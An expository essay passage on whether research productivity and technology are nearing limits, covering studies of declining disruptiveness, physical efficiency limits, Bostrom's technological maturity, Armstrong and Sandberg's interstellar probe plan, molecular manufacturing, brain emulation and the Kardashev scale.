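Research productivity, the growth in technology per unit of research effort, has fallen in most fields where economists have measured it. This could mean that a ceiling is near, but productivity would also fall if technology could improve forever and each improvement took more work than the last. Comparing particular technologies with their known physical limits is more informative. Some are already close to those limits, while others are still very far from them.

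### More researchers for the same growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity by dividing a field's growth rate by its effective number of researchers. It estimates that number by dividing research spending by a skilled worker's wage.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sustaining this steady growth of around 35% a year took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity halved roughly every ten years. The pattern is similar for crops. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, yields of the major US crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

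In medicine, how far research productivity has fallen depends on the measure. New drugs approved per unit of research fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2015. For cancer, years of life saved per scientific publication barely fell, but years saved per clinical trial fell almost fivefold. Across the US economy, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s.

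The figures for chips, crops and the economy all use percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the study, asks why that should be the benchmark. Measuring absolute gains instead gives a very different result for chips. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors per chip by about 3 million, so each researcher in 2014 was adding some 160,000 times as many transistors per chip as in 1971. Percentages are a sensible choice if people care about proportional improvements, but near a ceiling the absolute gains would shrink too, and for chips they had grown.

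### Less disruptive papers and patents

Sociologists have looked for a slowdown in citations. Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, used a score called the CD index, which is based on the idea that a disruptive paper makes earlier work obsolete, so later authors cite it without citing the papers it built on. Among the works of the next five years that cite either the paper or its references, let *F* be the number that cite only the paper, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only the references. Then

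CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*).

The score runs from −1, when everyone who cites the paper also cites its predecessors, to 1, when nobody cites the predecessors any more. Nobel-winning work can fall on either side of zero. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, while a 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which extended established theorems to calculate how electrons behave in matter, scores −0.22.

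In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Nature, 2023), Park and colleagues analysed 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.5 million patents from 1976 to 2010. The average disruptiveness score for papers fell by 92% in the social sciences, from 0.52 to 0.04, and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Scores for patents fell by 79% to 92% from 1980 to 2010. The final sample, including papers from other databases, was 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, according to the University of Minnesota's *Science and technology are becoming less disruptive*.

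In 2024 Holst and colleagues objected that missing data caused the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* must both be zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anybody cites it. If 30% of the papers from an early year have no recorded references and the rest average 0.05, the overall average is 0.335. If better record-keeping later reduces the 30% to 2%, the average falls to 0.069, a drop of almost 80%, even though science hasn't changed. Holst and colleagues found that most of the original documents did have references, which the databases had failed to record.

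In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park and colleagues used their critics' data and regression model and still found a significant decline, about as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's. This is good evidence of some decline, but not of the original figures of over 90%, which include the faulty scores. Studies that don't rely on citations also support a real decline. One analysis of the wording of US patents found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

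*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. Three of its five authors wrote the original study, and twenty of the listed studies use the same database, so the evidence is less independent than it would be from 105 unrelated studies. One exception, covering 1995 to 2015, found no trend beyond noise after adjusting for other factors.

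Researchers have found the same decline in disruptiveness in Japanese woodblock prints and Brazilian forró music, where physical limits were presumably not the cause. This is a strong reason not to treat the decline as a sign of a technological ceiling. A more likely explanation is that the first works in any tradition have few predecessors, so they look more original than later ones. The decline is also similar across scientific fields, and Park and colleagues point out that fields would be unlikely to run out of easy discoveries at the same time. They also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant, while average disruptiveness fell as researchers produced far more papers and patents that were less disruptive.

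The evidence so far on how AI affects these scores is mixed, and it covers research *on* AI, not research *by* AI. Wu and colleagues cite one study in which papers about AI became more disruptive after 2014 and another in which AI patents became less disruptive over the two decades to 2020. Because the index counts five years of citations, nobody can calculate it for the AI-written proofs of autumn 2026 until 2031.

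### Firms still produce ideas

Bloom and colleagues mostly infer the supply of ideas from growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, instead counted patents as a direct measure of ideas and matched them to confidential census records of US firms from 1977 onwards. They then examined separately how well research produces patents and how well patents produce growth.

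Neither link had weakened. Patents per dollar of research rose (by about 50%, according to Asterisk), and breakthrough patents per dollar, those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, tripled. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 1% could expect about 0.26% more patents, and by 2016 it could expect 0.48% more. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was as strong as ever. The part of that growth that patents don't explain did decline.

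Asterisk attributes the problem to markets. Productive firms take customers from unproductive ones less than they used to, so good inventions spread more slowly. *The Rising Returns to R&amp;D* (2025), another study of US census data, suggests a different problem. It finds that research in manufacturing has become more effective, but that new inventions also make rivals' technology obsolete sooner, so each gain lasts less time.

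These results don't contradict Bloom and colleagues as much as the titles suggest, because ideas can become cheaper to find while percentage growth becomes more expensive. Suppose a firm with 100 patents spends $10 million and gets 10 more. Later, when it has 200 patents, it spends the same amount and gets 12. The firm now gets a fifth more patents per dollar, but its stock of patents grows by 6% instead of 10%.

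Patents are also an imperfect measure, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, because the most important ideas may go unpatented. Still, their results are evidence against a nearby ceiling, since we would not expect breakthroughs per dollar to triple if firms were close to one.

### The same curve with and without a ceiling

Economists often describe the production of ideas with the equation

*Ȧ*/*A* = *αSA*<sup>−*β*</sup>,

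where *A* is the level of technology, *Ȧ* is how fast it rises, *S* is research effort, and *α* and *β* are positive constants. The left side is the growth rate of technology. Dividing it by *S* gives research productivity, *αA*<sup>−*β*</sup>, which falls as technology improves. The larger *β* is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate *n*. Technology can grow at a constant rate *g* only if *SA*<sup>−*β*</sup> stays constant. Since *S* rises at rate *n* and *A*<sup>−*β*</sup> falls at rate *βg*, the two must cancel, so

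*g* = *n*/*β*.

Technology then grows exponentially forever, while research productivity falls forever at rate *n*. If effort doubles every 13 years, *n* is 5.3% a year. With *β* = 3, close to the estimate for the US economy, technology grows by 1.8% a year and research productivity halves every 13 years. The model has no ceiling, yet it produces roughly the pattern that Bloom and colleagues found.

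Now add a ceiling *A*<sub>max</sub>:

*Ȧ*/*A* = *αSA*<sup>−*β*</sup>(1 − *A*/*A*<sub>max</sub>).

For *β* = 3 this equation has an exact solution. If *a* = *A*/*A*<sub>max</sub> is the fraction of the ceiling that technology has reached, and growth was steady while *a* was tiny, then

*g* = *n*(1 − *a*)(−ln(1 − *a*) − *a* − *a*<sup>2</sup>/2) / *a*<sup>3</sup>.

With effort still doubling every 13 years, this gives:

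| Technology as a share of the ceiling | Growth per year | Time for research productivity to halve |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 1.78% | 13.0 years |
| 1% | 1.77% | 13.0 years |
| 10% | 1.73% | 12.9 years |
| 50% | 1.45% | 11.9 years |
| 90% | 0.73% | 7.9 years |

Even halfway to the ceiling, research productivity halves only about a year sooner than it would with no ceiling. Nobody could detect that in real data, because estimates for different fields vary by far more. Growth slows by about a third of a percentage point, which a recession or a change in accounting could easily hide. The difference becomes obvious only near the ceiling, and going from half the ceiling to 90% of it takes only about 50 years in this example.

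Growth can also slow sharply without a ceiling. If research effort stops growing and *β* = 3, the first equation makes *A* proportional to the cube root of time. Technology that took 100 years to reach its present level would then take another 700 to double. People living through those centuries might well believe that technology had an upper limit, even though it would keep growing without one.

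*Draft for comment*, an essay on an online forum about progress, likewise argues that people have misread the work of Bloom and colleagues, and that ideas can get harder to find without progress stagnating. The economist Robert Gordon expects growth from innovation to end, while Tyler Cowen expects the current stagnation to pass. Falling research productivity alone doesn't show which of them is right.

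### Other reasons research gets harder

The burden of knowledge could explain falling research productivity without a nearby ceiling. Scientists have to learn existing knowledge before they can add to it, so as knowledge grows, they spend longer in training and specialize more narrowly. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors had become older at their first invention and worked in larger teams. Because this burden depends on how much is already known, it would reduce research productivity no matter how much remained to be discovered.

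The burden of knowledge doesn't fully fit the data on disruptiveness. Park and colleagues found that patents were less disruptive in fields with more accumulated knowledge, but that papers in such fields were more disruptive. Park and colleagues put more weight on how researchers use existing knowledge. Researchers increasingly cite themselves, older work and the same few famous papers, and they may spend too much time writing and too little reading.

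Institutions could be responsible too. According to studies that Wu and colleagues list, peer review suppresses unorthodox work, established researchers dominate their fields, and companies deliberately prevent disruptive inventions. Finally, economists may be measuring growth badly. A free online encyclopedia adds very little to measured output, although people would once have paid a great deal for one.

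These explanations matter because people could do something about them. Better teaching, different funding rules or an AI that has already read the literature might raise research productivity, but none of them could raise a ceiling set by physics. The clearest case so far comes from mathematics in autumn 2026, when AI solved hundreds of open problems in a few weeks. Mathematicians evidently had plenty of results within reach but lacked a good enough way to find them. Mathematics may be unusual, since nobody has to build anything or wait for a patient to recover, but this case shows that slow discovery can badly mislead people about how much is left to discover.

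### How far are technologies from their limits?

For some technologies, physics gives a limit that engineers can compare directly with their best machines. These are approximate figures:

| Technology | Best so far | Limit | Possible further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large electric motors | 99% of electricity becomes motion | 100% | 1.01 times |
| Silicon solar cells | 28% of sunlight becomes electricity | 29.4% | 1.05 times |
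| Gas-fired power stations | 64% of heat becomes electricity | 84% | 1.3 times |
| White LED lamps | 210 lumens per watt | 350 lumens per watt | 1.7 times |
| Solar cells of any design | 48% | 87% | 1.8 times |
| Conventional AI chips | 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule | 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 170 times |

The only limit on a motor's efficiency is the conservation of energy. For heat engines, the French engineer Sadi Carnot found in 1824 that the greatest possible efficiency is 1 − *T*<sub>c</sub>/*T*<sub>h</sub>, where *T*<sub>h</sub> and *T*<sub>c</sub> are the absolute temperatures of the heat source and the surroundings. A modern gas turbine runs at about 1,900 kelvin and its surroundings are at about 300, so its limit is 84%. Hotter turbines would have a higher limit, but their blades would need to survive the heat.

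A lumen measures light as the human eye perceives it. The limit for LEDs is not exact because it depends on how natural colours must look under them. A lamp that emitted only green light could reach 683 lumens per watt, but colours would look too unnatural under it for most people to want it at home.

The limit on a particular device can be much lower than the limit on the capability it provides, as solar cells show. Silicon can't absorb light below a certain energy, and it wastes the excess energy of light above it, so a silicon cell can never convert much more than 29% of the energy in sunlight. Engineers have nearly reached that limit. But they can stack several materials that each absorb a different part of the spectrum, and with unlimited layers and concentrated sunlight, the limit rises to about 87%. The completion conjecture is about capabilities, so the relevant limit is 87%, and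 the best existing cells are only a little over halfway there.

A technology that is close to its limit on one measure can still improve enormously on another. The price of solar panels has fallen by more than 99% since the mid-1970s, while their efficiency has only roughly doubled, and physics sets no obvious minimum price.

Chips have by far the most room to improve. The earlier central estimate for conventional designs was a 170-fold gain, and reversible computing could allow much more. Silicon solar cells, by contrast, have 5% left to gain. Yet chips are the standard example of falling research productivity, which is a good reason not to infer how close a technology is to its limit from how hard researchers have to work to improve it.

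However, the table is a biased sample. Physicists can calculate a limit for a motor because its purpose is simple and has one obvious measure. Nobody has a comparable limit for medicine, software or ways of governing a country. In those fields, we don't know whether we are 90% of the way to the best possible technology or have barely started.

### Vinding's case that growth must slow

In *The future of growth*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2017) thinks people are living in an extraordinarily brief period of fast growth. He cites Seth Lloyd's estimate that Moore's law, if it continued, would reach the ultimate limits of computation within about 250 years. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years, even if a civilization expands at the speed of light. Vinding adds limits on energy use and on the economy, much like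 those calculated earlier, and concludes that growth must fall to nearly zero very soon on a cosmic timescale.

This part of his argument is convincing, since exponential growth soon reaches any fixed maximum. Vinding also considers the objection that earlier predictions of limits failed. He replies that those predictions assumed fixed supplies of food or minerals, an assumption much less certain than well-tested physics.

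He is more tentative about whether the fastest growth is already over. The world economy grew by around 6% a year in 1965 and has grown by about 3% in recent years, even though the economy doubled three times in between. Earlier in history, he writes, three doublings had usually brought faster growth. But slower population growth accounts for about a third of this slowdown, and under the idea production function, slower growth in the number of researchers would reduce growth with or without a ceiling. He accepts that growth could speed up again, and mentions the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that the economy might one day double every week or two.

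*What might we infer about optimized futures?* goes further and argues that humanity may be close to some "end-state technologies", which nobody could improve in practice. The table supports this for motors and silicon solar cells. Vinding's example is computing, which he thinks could reach its end state within 250 years if current growth rates persist. Lloyd's calculation gives the longest time that the trend could last, not the time that engineers will take. If progress in computing has already begun to slow, as Vinding suggests in the earlier essay, the end state is more than 250 years away, and engineers may never reach it. Even a very advanced civilization might settle for something less extreme than Lloyd's ultimate computer.

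Vinding expects that once hardware stops improving, civilizations will still differ in their software, values and institutions. He concludes that people who want to influence the long-term future should perhaps work on values and institutions instead of better technology, since the hardware will probably end up much the same whatever they do. This is plausible, but Bostrom counts institutions as technology, so in his sense technological progress would not end when hardware stops improving.

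## What could a technologically mature civilization do?

Vinding expects advanced civilizations to end up with much the same hardware. Several writers have tried to list what that hardware would let such civilizations do. Living things already do some of the things on these lists, but nobody knows whether others are possible.

### The lists

According to Bostrom's 2013 paper, a technologically mature civilization could presumably colonize space with von Neumann probes, machines that build copies of themselves from whatever materials they find. It could also redesign human biology and build computers powerful enough to run superintelligent minds that were never biological, as well as whole-brain emulations, which are detailed software copies of particular brains. Bostrom adds that it might have other capabilities we can't yet imagine.

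*Deep Utopia* goes further, describing the reversal of ageing, manufacturing that puts every atom in its intended place, any sensory experience on demand, and precise control over one's own mood and personality. Bostrom calls the ability to modify oneself "autopotency", according to *New Book Summary*, an online guide to the book. In his review, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton mentions microscopic robots that would exercise people's bodies while they slept, and AI that would edit new knowledge into their brains so that they never had to study.

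Roots of Progress' *the unlimited horizon part 2* imagines "mastery over all aspects of nature", including a cure for every disease. Freethink's *What if humans mastered every aspect of nature?* argues that we could improve people mostly without exceeding what some people can already do. Raising the average person to the 99th percentile for traits such as strength, memory and mood would make them "effectively superhuman". But if ten such traits were independent, only one person in 10<sup>20</sup> would be in the top 1% for all of them. So although existing people show that each trait is possible, they don't show that one body could have them all.

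### Where the figure of 10<sup>54</sup> comes from

Bostrom estimates how many lives such capabilities could support. If Earth held a billion people at all times for the next billion years, there would be about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. His assumptions about the reachable universe imply roughly 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> stars, far fewer than the 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> mentioned earlier. If one star in 1,000 had a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years, the total would be about 10<sup>34</sup> years of human life.

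Emulations would make much better use of each star. Bostrom assumes that a star can power 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second and lasts 5 billion years on average, and that a brain performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. This gives

3 × 10<sup>19</sup> × (10<sup>42</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup>) × 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 10<sup>54</sup>

years of subjective life. He says this is equivalent to 10<sup>71</sup> operations, but his assumptions actually give about 5 × 10<sup>78</sup>. The printed figure seems to leave out the number of seconds in a year. The estimate of life-years is unaffected.

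The hardware assumption is modest. For a star like the Sun, 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second is 2.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule, about twice the central estimate for conventional chips. The total depends far more on whether emulations would be conscious, since it would fall from 10<sup>54</sup> to 10<sup>34</sup> if they weren't.

### Exploratory engineering and its record

Most of these claims rely on exploratory engineering, Drexler's method of reasoning from known physics. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, admit that it is much easier to show that a machine is compatible with physics than that anyone could plausibly build it. They therefore also assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that any task people can perform can be automated.

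The method has had some successes. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation that relates a rocket's speed to its fuel, and proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. The upper stages of the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon used those fuels. In 1945 Arthur C. Clarke calculated that three satellites at a height of 36,000 kilometres, each circling Earth once a day, could relay radio signals to nearly the whole planet. The first satellite to stay above one place reached orbit in 1964. Clarke was right about what such satellites could do, but he wrongly expected crews to live on board, partly to replace burnt-out valves.

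Robert Bussard's interstellar ramjet has fared much worse. In 1960 he proposed a spacecraft that would scoop up hydrogen as it flew and fuse it for power, so it wouldn't need to carry fuel. But ordinary hydrogen fuses so slowly that even the Sun's core produces less heat per cubic metre than a human body. In 2021 the physicists Peter Schattschneider and Albert Jackson calculated that one version of the magnetic scoop would have to be about 150 million kilometres long, the distance from Earth to the Sun. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* still gives its probes a scoop like Bussard's, though with a different engine. It also assumes that mature civilizations can turn matter into energy by feeding it to microscopic black holes, but calls its estimates of how much they would convert "effectively pure guesses".

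Other predictions have failed because they gave a date. According to Cogburn's *The Simulation That Failed*, the neuroscientist Henry Markram claimed in 2009 that the entire human brain could be simulated within ten years. That prediction failed, which is evidence about how hard the task is but not about whether physics allows it.

Nobody has counted the designs that failed, so the method's success rate is unknown. But Tsiolkovsky and Clarke had an advantage over Bussard. They relied on simple calculations and on parts that already existed in some form, such as rockets and radio, whereas nobody had built anything like Bussard's engine.

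### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg give numbers for nearly every step, which makes their paper a good example of exploratory engineering. They conclude that six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to launch self-replicating probes towards every reachable galaxy.

They would start by building a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Automated machines would use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into space, where other machines would turn it into mirrors and generators. These would beam more power back to Mercury, which would speed up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, a tenth of this energy lifts material off the planet, half the material is suitable, and turning it into working collectors takes five years.

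Sunlight at Mercury's distance provides about 9,000 watts per square metre. The first square kilometre of collectors turns about a third of this into power, supplying 3 billion watts, of which 300 million are used to lift material. Each kilogram needs 9 million joules to escape Mercury's gravity, so in five years the machines can lift about 5 million tonnes, enough for 670 square kilometres of new collectors. If the area grows 670-fold every five years, it reaches 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> square kilometres after 30 years, over twice what is needed to surround the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's more detailed calculation, the process takes 31 years, and most of the planet disappears in the last four.

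Those last four years are hard to believe because of the waste heat. Overcoming Mercury's gravity to take it apart would require 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules. Even if the launchers wasted only 10% of their energy and all the other work took place elsewhere, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 4,400 kelvin to radiate the waste heat away in four years, well above iron's boiling point of about 3,100 kelvin. At a surface temperature of 1,000 kelvin, taking the planet apart would take around 1,500 years. That is still very short on a cosmic scale, and thinner mirrors would require much less of the planet.

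### Launching the probes

Each probe would carry a replicator, which would land on an asteroid and build everything else from local materials. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, since an acorn can weigh as little as one gram and still grow into an oak. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, based on a design from 1980.

The solar collectors supply the energy to launch the probe, but it has to carry its own fuel for slowing down. The relativistic rocket equation is

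Δ*v* = *c* tanh(*u* ln(*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>)),

where Δ*v* is the change in speed, *c* is the speed of light, *u* is the exhaust speed as a fraction of *c*, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the probe's masses before and after burning the fuel. For nuclear fission *u* is about 0.04, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light must start about a million times heavier than it ends. The following times assume that the collectors turn a third of the Sun's output into useful energy and that half of this goes into the probes' motion:

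| Engine for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light's | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches | Time with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

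Energy is the most convincing part of the plan, because the Sun could still power the launches even if many of the other estimates were badly wrong. The engines are less convincing, because a fission engine couldn't keep running until only 30 grams remained. A bare sphere of uranium-235 must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction. If the lightest working engine weighed that much, each probe would have to weigh about 52,000 tonnes at launch. The Sun could supply the energy for those launches in a month, but the probes would need about four times the uranium that Armstrong and Sandberg estimate is in Mercury.

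"Eternity in Six Hours" suggests several kinds of launcher, including magnetic guns and lasers, but does not design one. Even if a gun accelerated a probe at 100,000 times Earth's gravity, it would need a barrel 14 million kilometres long to bring the probe to half the speed of light.

Dust is another serious problem. To expect one probe to arrive, a civilization has to launch

*R* = exp(*dAρ*)

probes, where *d* is the distance, *A* is the probe's cross-section and *ρ* is the number of dangerous dust grains per unit of volume. For the fastest probes *R* is about 31, so Armstrong and Sandberg send 40 to each galaxy. Ten times as much dust would raise *R* to 31<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 10<sup>15</sup>. Slower probes are much less vulnerable, but the calculation also assumes that each probe folds up until its cross-section is one square centimetre. A 35-tonne uranium probe that narrow would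 be 18 kilometres long. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves consider dust and the efficiency of the rockets their weakest assumptions.

The plan is good evidence that a mature civilization would have enough energy to reach other galaxies. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could build a 30-gram machine that still works after millions of years in space.

### How strong is the evidence for each capability?

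The best evidence that something is possible is that nature already does it. A detailed design based on known physics is weaker evidence, and the mere absence of any physical law against it is weaker still. Some claims are conjectures even about what is possible in principle. The table grades each capability by its least certain essential part:

| Capability | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
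| An end to ageing | Nature does it in some animals | A method that works in people |
| A swarm of solar collectors | Physics allows it and a design exists | Factories that can build more factories |
| Self-replicating interstellar probes | Physics allows them, but no complete design exists | A replicator that can live off an asteroid |
| General molecular manufacturing | Physics probably allows it, but only parts have designs | A way to build the first machines |
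| Brain emulation | Physics probably allows it, but no design exists | Knowledge of what to copy |
| Conscious digital minds | Conjecture | A way to tell whether a machine is conscious |

Superintelligence is less speculative than most of these, since AI has already outdone mathematicians on famous problems.

Solar-powered satellites are routine, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million of them as data centres. If each collected 100 kilowatts, together they would capture about 3 parts in 10<sup>16</sup> of the Sun's output. A full swarm would therefore need mining and manufacturing that can expand with hardly any human labour.

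Slow interstellar probes already exist. Voyager 1 has left the region dominated by the solar wind, but at its present speed it would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. Breakthrough Starshot, a project announced in 2016, aimed to use lasers to push tiny probes to a fifth of the speed of light, but it was on hold by 2025. Neither project involved self-replication. Bacteria can copy themselves, but they cannot do so from bare rock in a vacuum.

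### Drexler and Smalley on molecular manufacturing

Drexler proposed machines that would build objects by guiding molecules into exact positions. In 2001 Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, objected that such a machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a reaction. He argued that the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

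Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. They would bring reactive molecules together in the right position for ordinary chemical reactions to occur. Cells already do something similar with ribosomes, molecular machines that follow genetic instructions to build proteins. When the two men debated again in 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but said that they work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water.

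Drexler had the stronger argument against Smalley's "fingers" objection, because ribosomes show that programmable construction with molecules is possible. Smalley's doubts about how many materials molecular machines could make were more reasonable. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the machines' speed, error rate or range of products.

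Experiments have since supported parts of both positions. In 2003 a Japanese team used the tip of a microscope to remove and replace single silicon atoms by mechanical force, but working one atom at a time is far too slow for manufacturing. In 2025 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported enzymes, designed from scratch on a computer, that carry out a multistep reaction. This makes it more likely that people will build a wide range of things with proteins, but not necessarily the hard, diamond-like machines that Drexler had in mind. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a design for an assembler weighing 4 × 10<sup>−18</sup> kilograms, but say there is no known engineering pathway to it.

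### Bodies, brains and digital minds

Some animals barely age, if at all. In laboratory studies, the death rate of the hydra, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, did not rise with age. An adult human's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. If it stayed at 0.05% a year, roughly the risk for a young adult in a rich country, people would live for 2,000 years on average before dying of something other than ageing.

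The hydra constantly replaces its cells, but doing the same in a human brain would be dangerous because it might erase memories. Progress in mammals has been limited. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported in 2025 that two existing drugs together lengthened mice's lives by around 30%. In January 2026 US regulators cleared a human trial of a treatment meant to restore old cells in the eye to a younger state. The trial will test whether the treatment helps with eye disease, not whether it stops ageing throughout the body.

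*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) describes moving a mind into a computer either by gradually replacing parts of the brain or by scanning it and loading the result. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, with some 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The images took up 1.6 petabytes. At the same resolution, images of a whole human brain would take up over a million times as much, about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> bytes. That much data could fit in 17 grams of DNA at the storage density that Armstrong and Sandberg give.

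Storage is therefore not the main obstacle. A map of connections doesn't fully show how strongly each cell affects the next or how the connections change with experience. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, but nobody has used it to reproduce everything the worm does. The neuroscientist Dobromir Rahnev, whom Cogburn mentions, thinks uploading is very likely possible but might not happen for about 200 years.

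A perfect emulation might behave like a person without having any experiences. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that conscious machines might escape many biological limits on how long people can live and how much joy they can feel. In the best-known argument that such machines are possible, someone's neurons are replaced one by one with chips that do the same job. The person's behaviour wouldn't change, so if consciousness faded during the replacement, they would keep insisting that everything felt normal, which Chalmers finds implausible. But supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, think that an ordinary computer would not be conscious whatever program it ran.

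Experiments haven't settled whether digital minds could be conscious. In 2025 a large collaboration published a test of integrated information theory against a rival theory, and the results contradicted important predictions of both. The evidence for conscious digital minds is therefore much weaker than the evidence for solar collectors, but Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>54</sup> life-years depends on both.

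### What maturity could not supply

Even complete control over nature wouldn't let everyone have goods that depend on rank, because only one person can come first in each contest. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. No amount of economic growth can satisfy both. A civilization could hold more contests, so that more people could win something, or change people's desires so that fewer of them cared about winning.

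In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that Bostrom underestimates such limits. If one superintelligence wants to turn a mountain into candy and others have different plans for it, they can't all get their way. He expects competition to persist because some minds will copy themselves faster than others and pass on the traits that help them do so. Even a civilization expanding at nearly the speed of light would have finite resources, and a population growing by a steady percentage would soon outgrow them, as would growing energy use.

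This is a good argument against assuming that abundance will last, but it doesn't show that competition is inevitable. Schwitzgebel guesses that a world without reproductive competition would be unstable, since a single fast-growing lineage would restart the competition. A mature civilization might be able to stop that lineage. Armstrong and Sandberg, for instance, suggest that a dominant group could send "police probes" to other galaxies to stop anyone from escaping its control.

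Some achievements also lose their point if technology does the work. A machine could carry somebody to the top of Everest, but they wouldn't have climbed it unaided. Bostrom suggests that people could choose goals with rules about how to reach them, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* doubts that sport would survive so easily. If a computer could predict from their genes and training exactly how much every weightlifter would lift, there would be little reason to hold the competition. People could agree not to look at the predictions, though, and random gusts of wind would keep some other sports uncertain.

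Physics would rule out other wishes however advanced the technology. Unless something can travel faster than light, nobody will ever have a live conversation with a friend in another galaxy, or catch up with the light that left Earth in 1800 to see what people were doing then.

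## How can a civilization's technological level be measured?

The best-known scale ranks civilizations by how much power they use. The radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev introduced it in 1964 to help search for alien signals, and it works fairly well for that. But it is a poor guide to technological maturity, because a civilization's capabilities and energy use can grow independently. Other scales measure stored information, the size of the smallest things a civilization can manipulate, or efficiency, but each covers only part of what technology can do.

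### Kardashev's three types

Kardashev wanted to know what kinds of transmissions a radio telescope might pick up, and a transmitter's power limits how much information it can send over a given distance. Suppose it sends power *P* equally in all directions, and a dish of area *A* receives the signal at distance *d*. Kardashev allowed 100*kT* of energy per bit to overcome noise at temperature *T*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so the dish can receive

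*PA* / (4π*d*<sup>2</sup> × 100*kT*)

bits per second. With a dish 100 metres wide, noise at 10 kelvin and a distance of 1,000 light years, a transmitter using as much power as humanity did in 1964 could send one bit every eight minutes. One with the power of the Sun could send 200 billion bits per second.

He therefore sorted civilizations into three types, in definitions that Ćirković (2016), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, quotes in full:

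- Type I has a technological level close to Earth's in 1964 and uses about 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> watts.
- Type II can harness the energy of its own star, about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts.
- Type III has the energy of its own galaxy, about 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> watts.

Kardashev calculated that growth of 1% a year would take humanity to Type II in 3,200 years and Type III in 5,800, and saw no reason to expect much slower growth. According to *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (2019), he also singled out two newly discovered radio sources, CTA 21 and CTA 102, because their signals peaked near the frequency he thought best for interstellar communication. Both turned out to be natural.

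The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested decimal steps between the types in 1973. In modern form, his scale is

*K* = (log<sub>10</sub> *P* − 6) / 10,

with *P* in watts. Humanity used 600 × 10<sup>18</sup> joules in 2025, an average of 1.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts. The logarithm of this is 13.28, so *K* = 0.73. Ten times as much power always adds 0.1.

The two versions define Type I differently. Humanity already uses almost five times the power of Kardashev's Type I, but only about a 500th of Sagan's, which is 10<sup>16</sup> watts. Many later writers define Type I as using all the sunlight that reaches a planet, which for Earth is 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts, or *K* = 1.12. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) uses a looser definition, "full mastery of all its planet's resources", by which humanity is nearly Type I. Whether humanity is about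 to become a Type I civilization therefore depends on which definition a writer uses.

### Why energy is a poor measure of maturity

A civilization that reached technological maturity while it held little more than its home planet might start near Type I and climb to Type III over millions of years by building more of what it already had, without inventing anything new.

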